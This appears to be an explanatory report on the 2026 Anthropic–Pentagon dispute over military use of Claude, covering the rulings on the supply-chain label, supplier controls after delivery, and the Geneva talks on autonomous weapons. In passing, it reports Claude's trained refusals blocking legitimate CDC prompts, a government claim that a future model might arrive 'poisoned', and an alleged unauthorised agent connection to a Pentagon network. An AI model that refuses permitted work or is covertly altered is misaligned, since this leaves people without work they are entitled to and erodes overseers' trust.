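The Pentagon can also test reliability itself, because the department and outside cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before it goes into service, using prompts that imitate real work and without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic has probably seen many more of its models' failures than any customer has, but Lin's ruling includes no error rate for Claude in a weapon, so outsiders cannot judge how far from ready it was.

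The Pentagon's position also has a weakness, because "lawful" rules out little. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon itself writes, lets officials approve fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" includes the weapons Anthropic wanted to exclude. This weakens the claim that existing rules already settle the matter, but not the claim that elected officials should be the ones to change them.

Anthropic also excluded only a narrow range of uses. The company entered the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest during the dispute, so it did not object to all work on drones. The contract would probably have allowed Claude to recommend targets, no matter how quickly an officer approved them.

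### Two labels and two courts

Hegseth had applied the supply-chain label under two laws. On 9 March Anthropic challenged its use under one law in the federal district court in San Francisco and under the other in the appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the label under Section 3252 |
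| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the label under the Supply Chain Security Act, but sped up the case |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and struck down the Section 3252 label |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the Supply Chain Security Act label by two votes to one |

The government appealed the March ruling, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

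Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin held that this means covert acts, and that a company arguing openly about its terms is not a saboteur. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had it, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive already "poisoned".

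Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The Supply Chain Security Act is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not why, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The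 majority also gave weight to possible software updates and to past refusals that Anthropic had since fixed, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the same list. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

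The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the two laws use different words. But Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute. The majority pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic published its views. Lin saw the same negotiations as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage.

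The ban therefore still applies to Pentagon work, including work by contractors, but not to the whole federal government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November.

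By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would, based on three major cases since 2018, which is a small sample. Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two exclusions Lin describes, and Freedom Bunker does not report which version of the terms Michael meant.

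### Whether a supplier's limits survive delivery

The lawsuits are about whether a supplier may limit military use of its model. A supplier's ability to enforce a limit in practice depends on the kind of limit and on who runs the model.

| Limit | How it works | Would it stop someone connecting the model to a weapon after delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer promises not to use the model in certain ways | No, though the supplier can sue or stop selling if it finds out |
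| Usage policy | The supplier lists forbidden uses, and the contract makes the list binding | No, for the same reason |
| Model training | The supplier trains the model to refuse certain tasks | Sometimes, if the model can recognise the task |
| Hosted access | The supplier runs the model on its own computers and can cut the customer off | Yes, if the supplier notices in time |
| Staff on site | The supplier's engineers work alongside the customer | Only if they see the connection and the customer listens to them |

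For Claude Gov, Anthropic's two exclusions existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no technical means to enforce them, could not read the Pentagon's prompts and could not change or switch off a model it had delivered. One safeguard gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the safeguard could not block anything. An engineer who wrote a program to pass Claude's answers to a drone's weapon interface would have broken the contract, and Anthropic might never have known.

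Training is different because a refusal stays in the model wherever the customer installs it. The D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. This is compatible with Lin's finding, since a model can refuse a request without being able to enforce a contract. But the model has only the information it is given. If an engineer asks it to mark the truck in a photograph, it can't determine whether the next program will use the result to count trucks or to attack one.

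Trained refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. If a system defending a base against missiles refused in a similar way, people could die. The Pentagon's concern about hidden limits is reasonable even if Anthropic never intended harm.

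Hosted access is the most effective limit. OpenAI could cut off the hobbyist with the voice-controlled rifle because he was using its servers. An army has good reasons to refuse hosted access, because its enemies could attack the connection and the supplier could see secret operations. Placing the supplier's staff on site would reveal less to the supplier, but the army would decide what they saw and could send them home.

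A user may also connect a model without asking anyone. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* relays a WIRED report that a contractor did this on an unclassified Pentagon network. Accenture says investigators found the allegation to be without merit.

### What the other laboratories accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He had just lost the customer to a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence about whether the layer works.

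Who runs the layer would matter more. If OpenAI runs it on its own servers and can block requests, the layer is a form of hosted access and could stop some forbidden uses. If the Pentagon can change the layer or turn it off, OpenAI has no more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

Hegseth's January instruction covered every contract for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and xAI all faced the same demand. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" with no exceptions cannot object when the Pentagon puts its model in an autonomous weapon that officials have approved, whatever principles it publishes for its other customers. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, which suggests that staff at those companies did not all agree.

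Because the Pentagon has several suppliers, any one company's refusal matters much less to it. Anthropic's clause could prevent the use of Claude in an autonomous weapon, but not the use of a competitor's model.

### The contract rules in NSPM-11

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, made the Pentagon's side of the argument policy for all national-security agencies. It also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system they depend on. They must also obtain AI from many suppliers and, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies.

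These rules appear to prohibit a supplier from keeping the power to cut a customer off, which is what makes hosted access effective. The supplier could still run the computers, but only if it gave up that power. Staff on site could give advice but could not have the means to block anything. An agency could in theory accept a usage policy, because a policy gives the company no technical capability. But if a company insisted on its policy with several agencies, that might be the kind of conduct that requires them to end its contracts.

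Training is harder to classify. A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks before delivery has not modified a system that anyone was using, but the model's refusals could still "prevent use" of it for those tasks. Either way, after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can treat such training as a supply-chain risk and as grounds for excluding the supplier. Training is the only limit in the table that stays in a model after delivery without the supplier's further involvement.

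The ban on modification helps keep weapons within their approved scope, but the rules also prevent a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault from disabling the model on its own. The supplier has to persuade the customer to act, which may take time if troops are relying on the system.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to respect civil liberties and forbids unlawful surveillance of Americans, according to the Associated Press. This partly meets Anthropic's concern about surveillance, but Amodei had objected that existing law had not caught up with AI.

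### Replaceable models under state control

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose a design that would make disputes like this one less damaging. They argue that a state should control six things: which outputs may inform which actions, which model does which task, which version is in use, when a model must refuse or ask for review, what the system records, and who gives final approval. A supplier can weaken that control by building restrictions into its model, updating it, withdrawing it or keeping its workings hidden. Soldiers may also gradually adapt their habits to what the model allows.

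In this design, commercial models only analyse data and suggest options. State-owned software sends each task to a model, converts the answers into a common format and checks them against the state's rules. People then review the result, and only authorised officials can turn it into an order. If one supplier withdraws, the state switches to another model and keeps the same rules and records.

Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and report no experiments. They also keep the internal methods of their design secret, and one of the institutions listed on the paper is named after the design. But they suggest a useful test of whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy or withdrew. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that reviewing each use separately would be slow and expensive. This supports their diagnosis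 that the military had become dependent on particular models, but it is not evidence that their design would solve the problem.

Replacing a model is also risky because the new model's confidence scores may be less reliable. As a hypothetical example, suppose the state's software forwards every target to which a model assigns at least 90 per cent confidence. If 1 in 100 of those targets is wrong with the original model, an overconfident replacement might raise that to 1 in 10. The officers reviewing the targets would then see mistakes ten times as often, even though the rule and the format had not changed. The state would have to test each replacement in the whole system before relying on it. If the model was part of an approved autonomous weapon, the swap could also require both senior reviews again. A backup is quick to use only if officials have tested and approved it in advance.

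The design protects the state from its suppliers but has no safeguards against the state itself. If Claude refused a task, the software could send the task to a model that would do it. The officials in charge of the rules could also loosen them.

Wei and Shu's most useful requirement for weapons is "non-self-execution", which means that a model's output can never directly trigger the use of force. An interlock at the weapon interface could enforce this for every supplier's model, including one a contractor connected without permission. It would prevent a language model from running a fully autonomous weapon, as Anthropic wanted, without giving any company the veto that the Pentagon opposed. But the Pentagon has not promised to give up such weapons, and under this design it could remove the interlock at any time.

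## Legal review of modified weapons and the Geneva talks

A government can refuse to join a treaty, but it cannot change one alone the way it can remove its own interlock or rewrite its own directive. A 1977 treaty already requires most governments to check whether each new weapon is legal, and diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than a decade about whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. Software complicates both the reviews and the talks, because an update can turn a weapon into a different one after lawyers have approved it.

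### What Article 36 requires

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, protects civilians in wars between states. Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. A weapon that nobody could aim at soldiers without also hitting civilians would break the law in all circumstances. Other weapons may be legal within limits, for example if troops keep them away from towns.

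Only parties to the Protocol have this duty. Russia and Ukraine are parties, but the United States and Turkey are not. The United States still reviews new weapons under its own policies, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomy. Article 36 does not require a state to publish or share its reviews. If Russian lawyers examined the software in the drones found around Zaporizhzhia, outsiders cannot know what they concluded.

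The Protocol does not define "new". In a 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advises states to review an existing weapon if a modification alters its function, and to repeat the review if a weapon is modified after passing. The guide is not binding. Its advice is easy to follow when an army fits a different warhead, but much harder when only a file has changed.

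### Software that changes every week

Suppose a company sends an army a new version of its drone software every week. One version fixes the battery display. The next retrains the drone to recognise tanks under a new kind of camouflage, and the one after that adds supply trucks to the drone's targets.

Changing the drone's battery display doesn't require legal review. Adding trucks to its targets does, because civilians drive similar trucks, and a drone that was lawful against tanks in open country might not be lawful on a main road. The camouflage update is harder to judge because, although the drone is still meant to attack only tanks, software trained to recognise a tank under netting may also mistake a covered tractor for one. Lawyers can't assess that risk until engineers have tested the update.

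Government experts met in Geneva in the week of 31 August 2026 and tried to write a rule for reviewing modified weapons. Their arguments are recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, machine-generated transcript. A draft clause would have extended legal review to later changes that affected how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. Pakistan supported the clause and said it mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. The United Arab Emirates could accept it if only changes with a "substantial impact" counted. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had objected to a similar qualifier in an earlier draft because it thought states would use it to excuse too much.

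Russia wanted to delete the clause, arguing that the ordinary idea of a legal review already covered it. The United States proposed either deleting the clause or narrowing it to say that states should review a change if it might make every use of the weapon illegal or greatly alter when troops could legally use it.

The American wording would probably cover the trucks but might not cover the camouflage update. It is also hard to apply, because someone has to estimate the legal effect of a change before deciding whether to ask the lawyers about it. The draft clause is easier, since an engineer can usually tell whether an update touches the targeting software. But if the makers retrain a drone every week, lawyers could face about 50 reviews a year for a single model, and they would soon be signing them without much thought. Gregory Allen's suggestion to approve the retraining procedure instead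 of every update would help here too.

A weapon that learns while in use is even harder to review. It changes without anyone developing, acquiring or adopting a new version, so there is no obvious moment for an Article 36 review, yet after a month it may attack things that it ignored in its tests. Lawyers could approve limits on the learning, allowing the weapon to improve at recognising tanks but not to add other kinds of target. Or the army could switch off learning during missions and treat each batch of learning as an update. Turkey's delegate told the experts that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems. That is reasonable, but such limits become more necessary as a weapon becomes less predictable.

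The experts' report omitted the clause on modifications. A week after they finished, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects missing from the report, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree on "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed". The report has a paragraph on legal reviews in general, but each state decides for itself when an updated weapon counts as new.

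### The convention and its consensus rule

The experts were working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

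In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the words of the mandate reproduced by the United Nations (2025). This meant drafting the parts of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The experts met formally for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. Their report is officially dated 4 September 2026, although the meeting had run into the early hours of 5 September and the chair had proposed stopping the clock.

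### What states agreed in September 2026

The report defines lethal autonomous weapons, in what diplomats call a "characterization". The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that could identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The experts kept revising the wording until the last day.

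According to another United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch put on record that day the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on purpose. He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". If the people planning an attack have identified a particular formation, they have chosen the targets themselves. If they name only a class of object and the system decides which ones to attack, the system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

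The Pentagon draws almost the same line between a group and a class of targets, but its directive also takes a weapon's intended use into account. The Geneva definition does not include intended use, so a drone that can choose its own targets would probably be a lethal autonomous weapon as soon as an army used it. But In den Bosch called the definition a working one and gave his explanation orally, so a government could dispute it later.

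It took the experts years to agree on the phrase "control and human judgment" to describe what states need to comply with the law of war. In 2025 the United States argued that "human control" was a new term with no basis in that law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It accepted the new phrase in 2026, but the phrase leaves a lot open to interpretation. Italy said people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". Turkey stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. A commander who sends a drone to look for trucks along a road could claim to have exercised "control and human judgment".

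The draft before the experts that week also mentioned limits on the types of target, and on the duration, area and scale of an attack, as ways for people to control a weapon's effects. According to a Washington Post investigation relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day and removed a stronger protection, a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. They also removed language requiring the weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the final version no longer refers to design and development, or to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators work out why a weapon attacked something.

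Russia objected that it did not understand how anyone would apply these terms in practice, and offered to work on defining them. The United States objected that the law of war contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon, and wanted to tie any testing to existing rules, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Under its own proposal that week, states would have tested reliability.

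Pakistan gave the best answer. The draft asked commanders to judge in advance whether an attack would be lawful, which they cannot do if they cannot predict how the weapon will behave. It also asked states to investigate suspected violations, but investigators need a trace of what the weapon did, and the investigators in Zaporizhzhia had none.

In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". Austria, which wants a treaty, said the report was well below its expectations but "no minor feat". The report is not binding, and Turkey agreed to it only on that understanding.

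### The review conference of November 2026

The next decision was up to the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it start negotiations on new rules, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. According to reports from the conference, around 100 states wanted binding rules.

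On the first day, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and delegates had to continue in an informal format. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* also reports that the United States proposed spreading any negotiations over five years, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted to finish them within one year.

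*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, marking them as disputed. During Friday night, the treaty's supporters dropped the word "protocol" and offered an instrument with binding and non-binding parts.

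At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3.30 a.m. the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

The conference ended on 21 November. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because this is the experts' first mandate to produce an instrument rather than just its elements, but any party can still refuse to make the result binding in 2028.

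Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian were less critical of the Americans. They said Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report. Russia's objections decided the final wording. But the United States and Israel had not agreed to a binding treaty either, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. If Russia had been more cooperative, the talks might therefore have produced a better mandate but still no treaty.

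### What each side wants

Russia holds that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons. In September it said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how its own people control these weapons. It also argued that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

The United States is more willing to discuss details. It wants experts to spell out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and it wants governments to exchange information about how they follow that law. Exchanging this information could be useful even without a treaty, because states now publish little about their reviews. But the exchanges would be voluntary, and a government could leave out its worst cases.

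China said in September that it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention. Its statement was a few sentences long and did not name any weapon it would give up. In November, The Guardian listed China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

The positions of several European governments are unclear. The Guardian listed France and Germany among those resisting a binding law, but both had joined 40 other states in 2025 in calling the draft ready for negotiation, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article. In September 2026 France said it could accept a negotiating mandate, and in November it was promoting a mix of binding and voluntary rules. France seems to want a compromise that the military powers might sign.

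The seven sponsors and their supporters want a protocol that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts others. The ICRC (2026), which has the most specific proposal, wants to ban systems that target people and limit other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, while a civilian truck becomes one only when an army uses it, for example to carry ammunition. Since recognition software cannot detect what a truck is carrying, the rule would prevent some of the worst mistakes. But it would also rule out many of Ukraine's attacks on Russian supply trucks, which is a serious disadvantage for a country under invasion.

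### The vote in New York

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by A News. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's resolutions in December. These resolutions show what most governments want but are not binding, and the instrument called for in October need not be binding either.

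In 2024 the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI, but a year later it voted against a similar one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the text risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

Løvold thinks supporters should now seek a treaty outside the convention. Governments banned cluster munitions this way in 2008. South Africa, India and South Korea have warned against splitting the talks, and South Korea stressed the need to keep the major states involved. A separate treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined it, but it could still bind many of the countries that buy drones and some that make parts for them.

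### Could a ban catch a drone that changes after sale?

Suppose a treaty banned weapons that choose their own targets and used the Geneva definition. A company sells an army 10,000 drones that can only follow a target a pilot has marked, so the sale is legal. Six months later the army buys and installs another company's software, which lets the drones pick targets from a class of vehicles.

On paper, the ban would apply once the army used the new software, which is the advantage of a definition based on capability. Under a definition based on design purpose, the army could have argued that the drones were still legal because their makers designed them to follow a pilot's mark.

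But "capable" needs a limit. If it included anything a drone could do after an update, the ban would cover almost every armed drone with a camera and a good enough computer, and few governments would accept that. Counting only the software installed at the time would let the army delete the program before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. In den Bosch tied the definition to systems in use, which fits the narrower reading better.

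A ban on that reading would do little about suppliers. The drone maker sold a legal product and the software company sold no weapon, while the definition in the December draft covered weapons and components working together. Turkey also opposed a draft paragraph on producing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring illegal systems, arguing that the law of war governs how armies use weapons and generally leaves such bans to separate treaties. Negotiators could close this gap by prohibiting the supply of targeting software to armies likely to put it on armed drones, but the same recognition software may be used to count cars or find people lost at sea.

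The clause that the experts dropped would have been more useful than a longer list of banned machines. It would have required the army to review the drones when the new software changed how they selected targets, regardless of who made the software or what the drones could do when they were sold. The army would still be reviewing itself, so the clause would work best if each drone stored a record of which software was running and who marked each target. Without that record, an army accused of breaking the ban could say that a pilot had chosen the target, and investigators would have trouble proving otherwise.
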